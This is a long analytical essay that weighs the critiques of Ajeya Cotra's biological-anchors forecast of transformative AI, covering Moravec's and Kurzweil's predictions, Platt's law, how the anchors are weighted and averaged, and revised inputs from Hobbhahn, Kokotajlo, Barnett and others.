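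Kokotajlo then looked at *Mind Children* itself. He relayed a reference to page 68, where Moravec writes of human equivalence in 40 years, or 2028. On page 70, Moravec describes robots that in half a century, or about 2038, would reason far better than people and move and perceive about as well. On this evidence the critics are right, and 2010 was Moravec's date for the hardware in a very expensive machine.

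The dialogue also makes him sound more precise than he was by having him say that two tenfold errors in the same direction would shift his date by only seven years. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, found that page 60 of the book allows 20 years for a thousandfold error. The dialogue's figure implies that computing power doubles about every year, and the book's implies every two years.

Moravec's later forecasts put AI further away. A 1995 *Wired* headline, recorded in Elon University's database of predictions, gives 2040 as his date for robots as smart as people. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec (1999) predicted that machines would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. If these headline dates represent him fairly, his forecast slipped by about 22 years between 1988 and 1999. Yet his hardware date hardly changed. In *Mind Children* he expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain by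 2030, and in *Robot Predictions Evolution* the date is still about 2030. He had raised his estimate of the brain's computing speed tenfold, to 100 trillion operations a second, but the price of computing was also falling faster. If the hardware stayed on schedule while AI slipped, he must have come to think that something besides hardware would hold AI back. That supports Yudkowsky's three-factor argument better than a failed prediction for 2010 would.

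### Platt's law

Yudkowsky also cites the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who calculated in 2001 that a brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and that a $1,000 computer would match it in 2023. This date is also based on hardware, and it had not yet passed when Yudkowsky wrote. More specifically, he objects that Kurzweil continued the same trend in computing power to 2059, decades after machines had matched people. At a talk in about 2004, Yudkowsky asked whether AIs that thought thousands of times faster than humans would speed up research and break the trend. Kurzweil replied that the trend would stay on track because of their research.

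Yudkowsky includes one of his own failed forecasts. In 1999, when he was 19, he predicted that AI would begin to improve itself beyond human level in 2020. He then cites the writer Charles Platt's generalisation that forecasters always place AI 30 years away. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge cited Platt in a 1993 speech, in which Vinge also predicted superhuman intelligence within 30 years. Cotra, writing in 2020, arrived at 2050, again 30 years away. Yudkowsky suggests that adjustable inputs let her model produce the number that people already found reasonable.

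The forecasts he discusses, together with Moravec's later ones, fit the law loosely:

| Forecast | Made in | Date given for AI | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, according to Yudkowsky | 1988 | 2010 | 22 |
| Moravec, *Mind Children*, page 68 | 1988 | 2028 | 40 |
| Vinge | 1993 | 2023 | 30 |
| Moravec, in *Wired* | 1995 | 2040 | 45 |
| Yudkowsky | 1999 | 2020 | 21 |
| Moravec, *Rise of the Robots* | 1999 | 2050 | 51 |
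| Cotra | 2020 | 2050 | 30 |

Kokotajlo posted a chart of many more forecasts, which the research group AI Impacts had compiled. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, drew Platt's line on it and judged that the law held up well enough for one made half in jest. Karnofsky disagreed, because he thought a trend line through the data would lie well away from Platt's and would have put Cotra's forecast more than 30 years out. Barnett fitted a trend line and agreed. He got a better match by leaving out every forecast later than 2100, which he admitted was arbitrary, and noted that the median forecast was 25 years ahead. Forecasters therefore seem to favor "a few decades" rather than 30 years in particular.

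A sound method should give roughly the same date whenever someone applies it, not a date that is always the same number of years away. The Open Philanthropy character claims that Cotra's method passes this test and would have pointed to about 2050 in earlier years too. Yudkowsky isn't persuaded, because he doubts that anyone can reconstruct an earlier forecast without using hindsight. Shimi considered Platt's law the least important part of the dialogue, since the other arguments don't depend on it.

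Karnofsky also questioned whether "a few decades" had been such a bad answer. He took Moravec's forecast to be 2010 to 2020 and thought it impressive for 1988, when nobody had a roadmap to AI and most people ignored the possibility. He added that it should look even better to Yudkowsky, whose median he guessed to be between 2025 and 2040. If AGI arrives in 2030, Moravec will have been 10 to 20 years too early about an event 42 years away. If it arrives in 2060, Karnofsky's own median, he will have been 40 to 50 years too early about an event 72 years away, which is much less impressive. But even a near miss would not vindicate the reasoning. Yudkowsky's character tells Moravec at the outset that AI could well arrive in 2010 even though the argument for that date is broken.

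In a comment on Yudkowsky's dialogue, Christiano wrote that forecasts resembling biological anchors seemed to have done relatively well against the alternatives, and he asked for evidence of a method that would have done better. A user named habryka replied that good forecasters often can't explain their methods and that their criticisms can still be useful. Christiano accepted this but maintained that "the trick that never works" was an overstatement without evidence on how often the trick had worked. The dialogue offers little such evidence. Its examples from before Cotra's report are a forecast that Yudkowsky seems to have misdated, a hardware prediction whose target date had not arrived, an anonymous calculation with no year attached, and his own guess as a teenager.

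## The case that the output repeats the priors put in

Yudkowsky suspected that Cotra's adjustable inputs let her arrive at a date people already found reasonable. Other critics argue more specifically that a few judgements decide the result and that the length of the calculation makes this hard to see, though they disagree about which judgements those are.

### Moore's law as the deciding assumption

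According to Astral Codex Ten, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model amounts to the assumption that Moore's law will continue. (Moore's law strictly describes the number of transistors on a chip, but here it means the steady fall in the price of a FLOP.) If prices fall for long enough, somebody can eventually pay for any training run, even one that repeats 500 million years of animal evolution.

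He supported this by assuming smaller falls in the price of computation and seeing how the chance of TAI by 2100 changed. The chance is 78% with Cotra's full projected fall, 52% if computation becomes only about 860 times cheaper, and 34% if prices never fall again.

Dan Luu, a software engineer, took up the criticism in *futurist predictions*, an essay that scores the records of well-known futurists and finds that the best was right about 10% of the time. He thinks Cotra's method is not very different from theirs, and that her model "boils down to a few simple variables". He also thought its output made no sense, because he took the 34% to be the result of a 144-fold fall in prices, which would mean that a further factor of six added 18 percentage points. A commenter, who disclosed that Cotra is his wife, pointed out that this was a misreading, and Luu corrected the essay.

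Read correctly, the figures are unremarkable for a model that spreads its probability over some 20 orders of magnitude. The first three orders of magnitude add 18 points, or six each, and the rest add 26. The commenter counts four in the rest, so each of those also adds about six points. If the total is six, Cotra's stated ceiling, only three remain, and each adds eight or nine points.

The same figures also show that nostalgebraist overstated his case. Better algorithms and growth in spending still give a 34% chance of TAI by 2100 with no hardware progress. Before any trend reaches its ceiling, falling hardware prices account for only a little under a third of the growth in Cotra's effective compute (0.4 of 1.3 doublings a year).

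Alexander replies that Moore's law is one background assumption among many, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth first, and that the model is still useful for calculating a date given those assumptions. The comparison is too generous, because informed people disagree about how far computing prices will fall, while almost nobody expects the meteor. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* cites an estimate that the price of computation had recently been halving every 3.5 years, not every 2.5, and gives an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones are too optimistic. One reader replied that specialised chips and lower-precision arithmetic could make the price of AI training fall faster than that of computing in general, at least for a decade.

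This affects the forecast for the end of the century more than it affects the median. Replacing 2.5 years with 3.5 in Cotra's later trends delays a gain of seven orders of magnitude by less than two years, so the median hardly moves. But with the conservative inputs from her own sensitivity analysis, nobody comes close to affording the evolution anchor by 2100. Karnofsky had presented the affordability of that anchor as a conclusion that didn't depend on many of Cotra's estimates.

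Alexander concedes nostalgebraist's more general point that a complicated model can depend on one or two parameters its builder has only guessed. But he thinks nostalgebraist chose the wrong parameter. The rate of algorithmic progress, which nostalgebraist raised almost as an aside, turned out to matter more.

### Lin's doubt about the architectures

Jennifer Lin criticizes an assumption that comes before any of the trends. Her 2022 essay, *a review of the bio anchors report*, won a prize in a contest for criticism of effective altruism, and the judges singled out two of its arguments.

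Lin first gives reasons to doubt that the neural-network architectures of 2022 would scale up to AGI. If they would not, the neural-network anchors estimate the compute for a training run that would fail no matter how much compute it used. Cotra gives those anchors 65% of the total weight in her forecast.

Cotra can answer that if current architectures fail, researchers could still search for a better one, as evolution did, and that the evolution anchor estimates how much compute that search would take. In her second argument, Lin argues that nobody knows how to specify a set of architectures that contains one capable of scaling to AGI and can also be searched efficiently. If the set is too narrow, it leaves out whatever makes the brain work, and if it is too broad, the search may never find it. In either case, the evolution anchor no longer bounds the compute needed.

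One commenter called the review important but disagreed with it, and thought the dispute was mainly about priors. Lin seemed to him to give about a 50% chance that the brain relies on some special architecture that researchers can't find in this way. He thought Cotra gave it a 10% chance, and he considered even 5% generous given the history of AI.

Cotra's closest equivalent is the 10% she assigns to "none of these". Lowering it to 5%, while keeping the relative weights of the other anchors, raises the chance of TAI by 2100 from 78% to about 82%. Raising it to 50% reduces that chance to about 43%, so the model no longer has a median date this century. No trend in prices, spending or algorithms contributes to these differences. On this question the output does repeat the prior, and the only way to improve it is to find evidence about whether existing architectures keep improving with scale.

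### When averaging helps

The commenter jacob_cannell defended Moravec against Yudkowsky and thought hardware important, but he agreed with part of Yudkowsky's criticism of Cotra. He complained that she spreads probability over many anchors, most of them arguably not grounded in engineering knowledge. He said that readers can replace her weights with their own, but that most will just look at the default median.

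Karnofsky defends the model in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* as a tool for informing timelines, but this doesn't answer jacob_cannell's complaint about how people use a published number. Another reader of the debate said that in 2015 he had to forecast the 2025 market for carbon-fibre car parts, and found that reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart. He explained this in his introduction and, instead of giving a figure, wrote about how to respond to different events.

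Whether Cotra's averaging adds any information depends on what she is averaging. Suppose several people estimate the number of car dealerships in America by multiplying five guessed quantities, each typically too high or too low by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error in the product is a factor of about 4.7 (2 to the power √5) rather than 32. Averaging the people's estimates reduces the error further, because they are all noisy measurements of the same number.

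Cotra's anchors are rival hypotheses about what a transformative training run would look like, so averaging them does not cancel noise in this way. Averaging is a legitimate way to express her uncertainty about which hypothesis is right, but the result is only as good as the process that produced the hypotheses and their weights. One critic of Alexander's 2026 essay argued that this process had visibly failed. He saw an anchor whose value depends mostly on how many nematodes have lived as evidence that any number with a biological story attached could become an anchor, and as a reason to trust the more ordinary anchors less.

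His argument is too hasty. The evolution anchor is meant as a high estimate, and a crude high estimate can be useful even if its inputs are strange. But his argument does show that a defender has to justify each anchor's weight on its own merits.

David Roodman, who reviewed a draft for Cotra in April 2020, had the opposite worry, that averaging throws information away. In *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, he points out that all the frameworks are supposed to measure the same quantity. In Bayesian reasoning, someone with several uncertain measurements of one value multiplies the probability distributions together and rescales the result. Suppose one framework's estimate is centred on 10³¹ FLOP, another's is centred on 10³⁷, and they are equally uncertain. Multiplying them gives a single peak at 10³⁴, a value that is unlikely under both frameworks, while averaging them leaves two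 separate peaks. Roodman wanted Cotra to ask how the frameworks could be reconciled, rather than apply the rule mechanically. He came to favour a single framework with two levels of training, in which a search over designs (the counterpart of evolution) contains many complete training runs (the counterpart of growing up).

Several readers replied that multiplication makes no sense here. The first transformative model can't need both a short horizon and a long one, so the two anchors shouldn't be expected to agree as two measurements of the same thing would. They are right about the horizon anchors. If a parcel has a 50% chance of being in London and a 50% chance of being in Edinburgh, it doesn't follow that it is probably somewhere between them, in Leeds.

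Alexander's own defence is that the choice of anchors hardly matters. He says the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and the estimates barely change if you keep only the most plausible one, the medium-horizon anchor, which assumes a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. This follows from Cotra's weights. The three anchors with lower medians than the medium-horizon one have a combined weight of 35%, and the long-horizon anchor, the evolution anchor and "none of these" also add up to 35%. The overall median therefore has to fall close to the medium-horizon anchor's median, wherever Cotra sets that.

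The anchors do cancel out, but this depends on their weights. Under alternative weights that Cotra considered defensible (a third on the long-horizon anchor and those requiring less compute, 25% on "none of these"), the midpoint moves into the evolution anchor, whose median is about six and a half orders of magnitude higher. That would delay the median date by at least 17 years at her later pace, and by more once her trends reached their ceilings. If the other anchors make no difference to the median, as Alexander's defence holds, then the median is a single judgement about one horizon, which is close to what the critics said.

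### A worked mixture

A smaller version of the model makes it possible to see what each kind of input does. Take three anchors with medians of 10³¹, 10³⁴ and 10³⁷ FLOP, round numbers near those of Cotra's short, medium and long horizons, and give them weights of 25%, 50% and 25%. Let each be a bell curve in orders of magnitude with a standard deviation of two, so that about two thirds of its probability lies within a factor of 100 of its median. Suppose that effective compute stands at 10²⁷ FLOP in 2025 and then takes k years to grow by each order of magnitude, with k = 2.6 as in Cotra's later trends. If the mixture has a probability p of needing no more than 10ˣ FLOP, the forecast reaches p in the year

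year = 2025 + k × (x − 27)

The median of the mixture is 10³⁴, so the median date is 2025 + 2.6 × 7, or 2043. This is earlier than Cotra's median date because the small model has no ceilings and no "none of these" option. The next table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

| Version | Reaches 10% | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2033 | 2043 | 2053 |
| Middle anchor only | 2037 | 2043 | 2050 |
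| Weights of 50%, 30%, 20% | 2031 | 2040 | 2052 |
| Weights of 20%, 30%, 50% | 2034 | 2046 | 2055 |
| Every anchor twice as wide | 2028 | 2043 | 2058 |
| Anchors multiplied, not averaged | 2039 | 2043 | 2047 |
| Growth twice as fast (k = 1.3) | 2029 | 2034 | 2039 |

Alexander's claim holds for the median, which stays at 2043 when the outer anchors are removed. It is less true of the early dates. Without the anchor that requires the least compute, the forecast reaches 10% three or four years later, and people who worry about being caught unprepared care most about that part of the forecast. Multiplying the anchors also leaves the median unchanged, but it shrinks the gap between the 10% and 90% dates from 20 years to eight, which is false precision if the anchors are competing hypotheses.

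Fairly large changes to the weights move the median by three years in either direction, while doubling the growth rate moves it by nine. This is because in the formula the anchors determine x, while k multiplies the whole distance still to cover. Faster growth therefore brings every date forward and narrows the gaps between them. Alexander is also right that an error in the growth rate distorts the forecast more than an ordinary-sized error in the anchors.

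The growth rate and the spread combine in a simple way:

chance per year ≈ chance per order of magnitude × orders of magnitude per year

Cotra's distribution puts around 5% on each order of magnitude of FLOP, which her husband translated into a couple of per cent a year to summarise the whole model. A forecaster who knew only the two ends of the range could get much the same result. If she put 10% on "never" and spread the other 90% evenly from 10²⁷ FLOP to the evolution anchor's 10⁴¹, she would reach 50% at about 10³⁴·⁸ FLOP, or in 2045, two years later than the three-anchor version.

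This is good evidence that most of the detail in the anchors has little effect on the median. But biology did supply the upper end of the range, and changing that end moves the median. One commenter on Yudkowsky's dialogue asked what would change if brute-force evolution had needed 10⁶⁰ operations. In the even-spread version, an upper end of 10⁶⁰ delays the median from 2045 to about 2073. Readers therefore learn something from Cotra's report only if they accept evolution's computation as a sensible upper end, which Lin does not.

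### Humbali and the direction of uncertainty

Yudkowsky has a character named Humbali argue that if so much depends on priors, everyone should be less confident, and that less confidence means later dates. Humbali observes that Yudkowsky puts most of his probability on the years before 2050, while Open Philanthropy spreads its probability over more of the future. Since Yudkowsky might be wrong, Humbali says, he should flatten his distribution and so move towards Open Philanthropy's view of when AGI will come.

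Yudkowsky rejects the inference because a forecast can be wrong in either direction. The worked mixture supports him, since making every anchor twice as wide leaves the median at 2043 but moves the 10% date from 2033 to 2028. A forecaster who becomes less sure how much compute TAI needs should give more probability to both very late and very early arrival.

Humbali's argument is still partly right. TAI has not arrived yet, so probability can't spread into the past. In the mixture with the wide anchors, ruling out everything already affordable in 2025 moves the median about a year later. The effect is much larger for someone with a short timeline, who has little room to spread probability earlier. If she spreads her probability evenly over the next 20 years, her median is 10 years away, and stretching the range to 40 years to admit more uncertainty moves it to 20 years away.

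But that result depends on her decision to spread the probability evenly over calendar years. Suppose instead that she thinks in ratios, with a median of ten years, a 10% chance of arrival within five years and a 90% chance within 20. If she doubles her uncertainty on that scale, the 10% point moves to two and a half years and the 90% point to 40. Her median stays the same, but her chance of TAI within five years rises from 10% to 26%. Her average wait does get longer, from just under 12 years to 18, because the possibility of a very late arrival raises the average.

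Yudkowsky's objection succeeds against Humbali's general rule, because uncertainty alone does not determine whether the median should move, and on a logarithmic scale it makes an early arrival more likely. The objection does not show that his own dates are right, since someone who is certain of an early date may still have to adopt a later one after admitting doubt.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report* shows how easily the two questions get mixed up. It proposes replacing Cotra's single figures for growth with ranges, as other critics also suggested, and assuming slower progress in hardware. It concludes that the forecast should become both wider and later. A reader replied that the extra width was a reason to give more probability to TAI by 2030, because it thickens the early tail as well as the late one. The later date therefore has to come from the hardware argument, which is a specific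 reason to expect delay. Lin's doubts about architecture are another such reason, and neither follows from general humility.

Alexander accuses many of the model's less careful critics of the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", in which people notice that a forecast might be wrong and carry on as if nothing unusual will happen. Cotra's forecast gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as those Alexander considered typical in 2026. In his view, people who dismissed the model as uncertain and relaxed should have become more concerned instead.

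## The case that the method is sound and the inputs are wrong

Several critics accepted Cotra's basic method of comparing the compute a transformative model needs with the compute a project can buy, but disputed her inputs. Some arrive at dates up to 20 years earlier than hers, and others would add decades.

### Hobbhahn's revised inputs

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn collected his objections to Cotra's inputs, edited her code to match them and reran the model. His best-guess inputs give a median of about 2036, and a more aggressive set gives about 2032. The last column of the table is his personal view, which also allows for things the model leaves out.

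| Input or result | Cotra | Best guess | Aggressive | Personal view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2–3.5 | 1.3–1.6 | 1–1.3 | 1.3–1.6 |
| Years for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Model's FLOP per second relative to the brain's, in orders of magnitude | +1 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Lifetime anchor | 5% | 10% | 16% | 10% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 24% | 40% | 30% |
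| Medium horizon | 30% | 35% | 20% | 31% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| Genome anchor | 10% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Evolution anchor | 10% | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| 10% chance by | 2032 | 2025 | Before 2025 | 2028 |
| 50% chance by | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 | 2041 |
| 75% chance by | 2085 | 2052 | 2038 | 2058 |

Hobbhahn's change to the size of the model probably affects the forecast most. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need ten times the brain's computation, while Hobbhahn's best guess is about a third of the brain's. People learn from little data and can't split their learning across many copies of themselves, so he suspects the brain is bigger than it would need to be if it learned as machines do. The difference of one and a half orders of magnitude in model size becomes about three in training compute, which brings the forecast forward by nearly eight years at Cotra's later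 pace.

His reason doesn't quite fit her formula, though. He says a smaller network makes up for its size by learning from more data, but in the formula a smaller network needs fewer samples. He could answer that even this reduced number of samples is far more than a person gets in a lifetime.

He also thinks Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress. He thought transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, were improving faster than the image-recognition systems she relied on. Her estimate also left out compilers, software libraries and other tools that get more out of specialised chips, and ignored how AI helps AI research, for example by finding faster ways to multiply matrices. With his best guesses and Cotra's figure for spending growth, effective compute grows tenfold in about 2.1 years rather than 2.6.

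His new weights matter much less to the median. He cuts the genome anchor because he sees no plausible way to translate bytes of DNA into network parameters. He cuts the evolution anchor because gradient descent is far more efficient than natural selection and engineers can build in what people already know. But in his best guess, the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors together still get 35% of the weight, the same as in Cotra's version, so the median stays within the medium-horizon anchor. The new weights mainly bring forward the early dates. Those three anchors get more than half the weight only in the aggressive version, where they total 57%.

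Hobbhahn's dates, like Cotra's, mark when somebody could afford the training run. He allows up to four more years for engineering, training and economic effects.

He also thinks the model is overconfident, because it treats the halving times for prices and algorithms as fixed values when they should be distributions that change over time. He widened his personal forecast by hand to compensate. In the three-anchor mixture worked through earlier, an error in k, the number of years per order of magnitude, matters more the further a requirement lies above the 2025 starting point of 10²⁷ FLOP. If k could be 0.7 years higher or lower, the date for a requirement of 10²⁹ FLOP could move by 1.4 years either way, and the date for 10⁴¹ FLOP by almost ten. Fixed trends therefore overstate the precision of the late dates much more than that of the early ones.

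### A trillion times more compute

Hobbhahn kept the anchors and changed their weights. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (an OOM is an order of magnitude), asks readers to judge the compute requirement directly. He had gone through Cotra's report several times, listing his disagreements, and found that most of them hardly changed the forecast date. He wrote about the largest one, which was over how much compute TAI would need.

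In his thought experiment, a "Compute Fairy" makes every computer a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match. Researchers spend the next five years with the ideas they really had at the time, but where DeepMind used 10²³ FLOP to train AlphaStar, it can now use 10³⁵. He imagines five things they might build:

- OmegaStar is AlphaStar enlarged by seven orders of magnitude, to the size of a human brain. It learns to play the 30,000 games in the Steam online store and to predict text, images and video.
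- Amp(GPT-7) is a language model with 10¹⁷ parameters that splits a task into parts, hands them to copies of itself and combines the results. Its developers run 50,000 variations on this arrangement, keep the best and repeat the process for 50,000 generations.
- Crystal Nights reruns evolution in a virtual world. Cotra's figure for this is 10⁴¹ FLOP, so the simulation has to be a million times more efficient than nature. Kokotajlo would start with large-brained animals, make big brains cheap to feed and breed directly for intelligence.
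- Skunkworks designs machines in simulations that use a million times more compute than today's, trying a thousand variants in each of a thousand generations.
- Neuromorph builds a rough copy of a scanned human brain out of detailed models of neurons. It runs 100,000 such brains for a simulated year, adjusts the design and repeats this 100,000 times.

He then asks how likely TAI would be to appear by the end of 2020 in this world. The answer is also the probability that 10³⁵ FLOP is enough with 2020 methods, which is what Cotra used the anchors to estimate. He reads the median of her distribution as roughly 10³⁵, so her answer would be about 50%. His own answer is 90%, or 99% before allowing for unknowns and other people's disagreement.

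To turn this answer into a date, Kokotajlo keeps the shape of Cotra's distribution below 10³⁵ FLOP and scales it up to match. If the answer is q, the new median falls where her original forecast reached a probability of 0.25/q. For an answer of 80%, that is her 31% mark, a little after 2040 and about ten years before her median. An answer of 90% moves the median only to her 28% mark, and an answer of 100% to her 25% mark. He thinks this understates the effect, because the method leaves an implausibly sudden drop in probability at 10³⁵ FLOP.

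One reader objected that the five systems show at most what 10³⁵ FLOP could do, and give no reason to expect success with far less. Kokotajlo answered that someone who rules out the largest compute requirements should redistribute their probability over all the smaller ones. That is correct, but how early the new dates are depends on the shape of the distribution below 10³⁵ FLOP, which in his calculation still comes from Cotra's anchors.

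Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, objected that if Neuromorph would work for a human brain, someone should already have done it for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Simulating a day in the life of 100 worms for 100 generations would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and cost $3. Kokotajlo replied that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron, because a genome can specify each of 302 cells individually but not each of billions. He thought Neuromorph was the least likely of the five to succeed, though still more likely than not. Shah expected it to produce gibberish, because so many details of the simulation have no obvious setting.

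Kokotajlo asked Shah why he doubted the other systems too, and Shah gave reasons that he attributed to Cotra's report. He said that engineers' designs don't tend to be much better than evolution's, and that reproducing evolution's work with current technology might take more than 12 extra orders of magnitude of compute. So the thought experiment lets people state a probability without mentioning biology, but some of them still use biology to arrive at it.

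### Reasons to expect later dates

In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Matthew Barnett expects computing prices to fall more slowly than Cotra does. Cotra knew that prices had recently been halving only every three to four years. She chose a halving time of 2.5 years partly because the older, faster trend had lasted longer and survived several changes in hardware, and partly because Nvidia's A100 chip was a big advance on its predecessor. Barnett finds both reasons weak. He attributes the slowdown mainly to the end of Dennard scaling, the pattern by which transistors used less power as they shrank, and sees little prospect of a new technology that would restore the old pace. He grants that slower hardware progress would put more pressure on researchers to improve algorithms, but adds that it would also leave them less hardware for testing their ideas.

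A reader of the critique added that the cost of chip factories sets an economic limit. That cost doubles about every four years, while the world economy doubles about every 25. A leading factory cost $17 billion in 2020, so if both trends continued, one factory would cost a year of world output by about 2080. Another reader replied that factories have also become more productive, which has kept the cost per chip steady. The first answered that nobody can build only a fraction of a factory. But Cotra's price trend levels off in about 2070, so this limit is more of a problem for the trend's later decades than for the years around her median.

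The main reply to Barnett is still that the price of AI computing is falling faster than his figures suggest, because of specialised chips and lower-precision arithmetic. In 2022 Hobbhahn also expected slower hardware progress, which was his only change that delayed TAI. In December 2023 he wrote that he had probably been wrong and that, with those advances included, hardware was improving faster than Moore's law. By then his median date for TAI had moved to 2030 or earlier.

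Barnett had also argued in 2021 that forecasters were neglecting three sources of delay: new technologies usually take decades to spread, regulation can hold them back as it did nuclear power, and people overestimate how general AI systems are. He could not see, for example, how a descendant of GPT-3 would manage a corporation. He thought these delays would add a few decades even on some of Cotra's more optimistic assumptions. Readers replied that the delays were real but would add closer to five years. One added that the anchors are meant to estimate how much scale such general ability would take, so Cotra had not ignored the problem. Barnett later said he would rewrite his argument about generality, though he still thought regulation was underrated. Slow adoption and regulation make it less likely that TAI will promptly follow an affordable training run, a gap Cotra acknowledges, but they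 do not change the year in which the run becomes affordable.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, makes a much more extreme case. It defines AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, a stricter definition than Cotra's, which an automated scientist could satisfy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply ten conditional probabilities and get 0.4%. Five are the chances that people achieve what AGI requires: the right algorithms (60%), AI that learns faster than people do (40%), running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of a human worker (16%), cheap and capable robots (60%), and a massive expansion of chip and power production (46%). The other five are the chances of avoiding serious delay from regulation, AI itself, war, pandemics and economic depression.

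The lowest of the ten probabilities depends on one of Cotra's inputs, the brain's computing power. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second, at least 100,000 times her estimate. At her 2020 price of 10¹⁷ FLOP to the dollar, a model that used 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would cost $360 an hour to run, and her hardware trend alone would bring that below $25 by about 2030. A model that used 10²⁰ FLOP per second would cost $3.6 million an hour and would not fall below $25 until about 2063. Even if low running costs were certain, their overall probability would rise only to 2.5%, so most of their pessimism comes from multiplying the other nine probabilities.

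The main objection is to that multiplication. A commenter on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, the forum post about the paper, asked what the 60% for algorithms covered. The section supporting that figure already took into account the many ways complicated projects go wrong, and later sections then lowered the estimate for failure again. Success at one step might also make the others easier, for instance if better AI speeds up the building of factories. A reply in the same discussion defended the paper on the grounds that AGI can't help build the resources needed to train it, and that the estimates already allow for help from narrower or more expensive systems.

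A lot depends on whether the estimates actually account for success at one step making the others more likely. If ten independent steps each have a 60% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.6%. If success at the first step raises the chance of each of the others to 90%, that overall chance rises to 23%.

In Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Ege Erdil gives a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work, which is later than most forecasts. He sees no trend that points to full automation within a few years. He also argues that because AI systems need more examples than people to learn the same thing, they will at first need at least as much compute as the workers they replace. Hobbhahn drew the opposite conclusion from the difference in how people and machines learn. Both still use the brain as the unit of comparison, without a direct measurement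 to settle the conversion rate.

### What remains without the anchors

Hobbhahn, Kokotajlo and Barnett all accept the main claim Shulman and Karnofsky wanted to defend, that effective compute is a sensible scale for measuring the distance to TAI. A reviewer of Kokotajlo's thought experiment took it to assume that someone could soon obtain a trillion times more compute. Kokotajlo replied that he had not assumed this and was working within Cotra's framework, which estimates when the compute will arrive in a separate step. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept less of Shulman and Karnofsky's claim, since compute is only one of several obstacles in their calculation.

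They also concede a good deal to Yudkowsky. Kokotajlo can state his 90% without a biological anchor. Hobbhahn keeps the anchors, but he tells readers to mostly ignore the weights in his personal forecast, because he adjusted them to account for wars, pandemics and other things the model omits. He is then using the weights to draw a curve he already believes in, rather than to express how likely each biological hypothesis is.

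*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) places Cotra in a line of forecasters, beginning with Moravec and Kurzweil, who used the brain to estimate how much compute AGI needs. Unlike them, she estimated the compute for training rather than for running a brain, and she accounted for algorithmic progress. A forecaster can keep both changes without using the brain, but then needs another reason to put TAI at 10³⁰ FLOP, or 10³⁵, or 10⁴⁰. Kokotajlo's reason is that he can't picture his five systems all failing. Yudkowsky's objection to guessing the hardware requirement applies to Kokotajlo's judgement as much as to Cotra's.

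## Whether brains and evolution can bound the compute AI needs

Even if biology can't show how much compute TAI needs, it might provide an upper bound. The true requirement could be much lower.

A biological quantity is a ceiling on the compute AI needs only if people have, or soon find, a method that reaches human-level performance with no more compute than that. The brain proves that some process achieves human intelligence with a brain's computation, but nobody knows how to write that process as a program. Even the most efficient method people can use might need far more compute.

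Cotra accepts this condition. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a review Ahuja and Schmidt began in 2023, quotes the claim she commits to, that researchers could probably train a transformative model within a few years of trying if they had 2020 architectures and algorithms, unlimited data, and an amount of compute somewhere between a human lifetime's and evolution's. She adds that her forecasting model "wouldn't be a useful tool" for anyone who thinks this unlikely.

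### Whether an estimate can be both uninformative and too high

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the Open Philanthropy character asks how a calculation can be uninformative if it gives a soft upper bound. Yudkowsky answers that it gives a bound only if the imagined architecture can produce human intelligence at all, and he thinks it probably can't.

The character then presents Yudkowsky with a dilemma. If the route would work, the 2050 forecast is a soft upper bound, and it is probably too late because someone will find a route that needs less compute. If the route would not work, people's ignorance might mean they need far more compute than biology suggests, and Yudkowsky can't call the forecast predictably too late. Yudkowsky concedes that "there's some justice to that" and separates his claim that biology is little help in predicting timing from his claim that Cotra's dates are too late.

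The revised position is consistent, because someone can consider an estimate uninformative and still have separate grounds for thinking it too high. But the concession weakens his argument that knowledge is a ratchet, which shows only that known routes to AGI come to need less compute over time. If no known route works with any amount of compute, the first one that does could still need more than Cotra's figure. The ratchet argument implies that her figure is too high only if her route would work, which he doubts.

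The Open Philanthropy character also applies this reasoning to the past, arguing that in 1988 it would have led Moravec to expect engineers to improve on biology and build AI before 2010. Yudkowsky admits giving this criticism some weight, and recalls that he once spray-painted "Singularity 2005" on a T-shirt. He now thinks the right response to Moravec's estimate was "I don't know".

Kokotajlo avoids the dilemma by accepting that the route would work. He treats the long-horizon anchor, and even the medium-horizon one, as a soft upper bound, so he can say without contradiction that a median forecast of 2050 is too late.

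### Where a scaled-up GPT would level off

Yudkowsky, who doubted the route, suspected that if someone enlarged "the exact GPT architecture" to Cotra's human-sized network and trained it with the gradient descent methods of 2021, its performance would level off not far beyond GPT-3's. He guessed that it would behave about as GPT-4 would. GPT-4 did not exist yet, so he meant a modest improvement on GPT-3.

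Yudkowsky called the claim tentative and probably false, but Karnofsky replied that a slightly modified version seemed to him "tentative and probably true". Like Yudkowsky, he didn't expect the exact GPT architecture to produce TAI, but he thought something not too far from it was a strong contender, especially if researchers had decades to develop new techniques and training environments.

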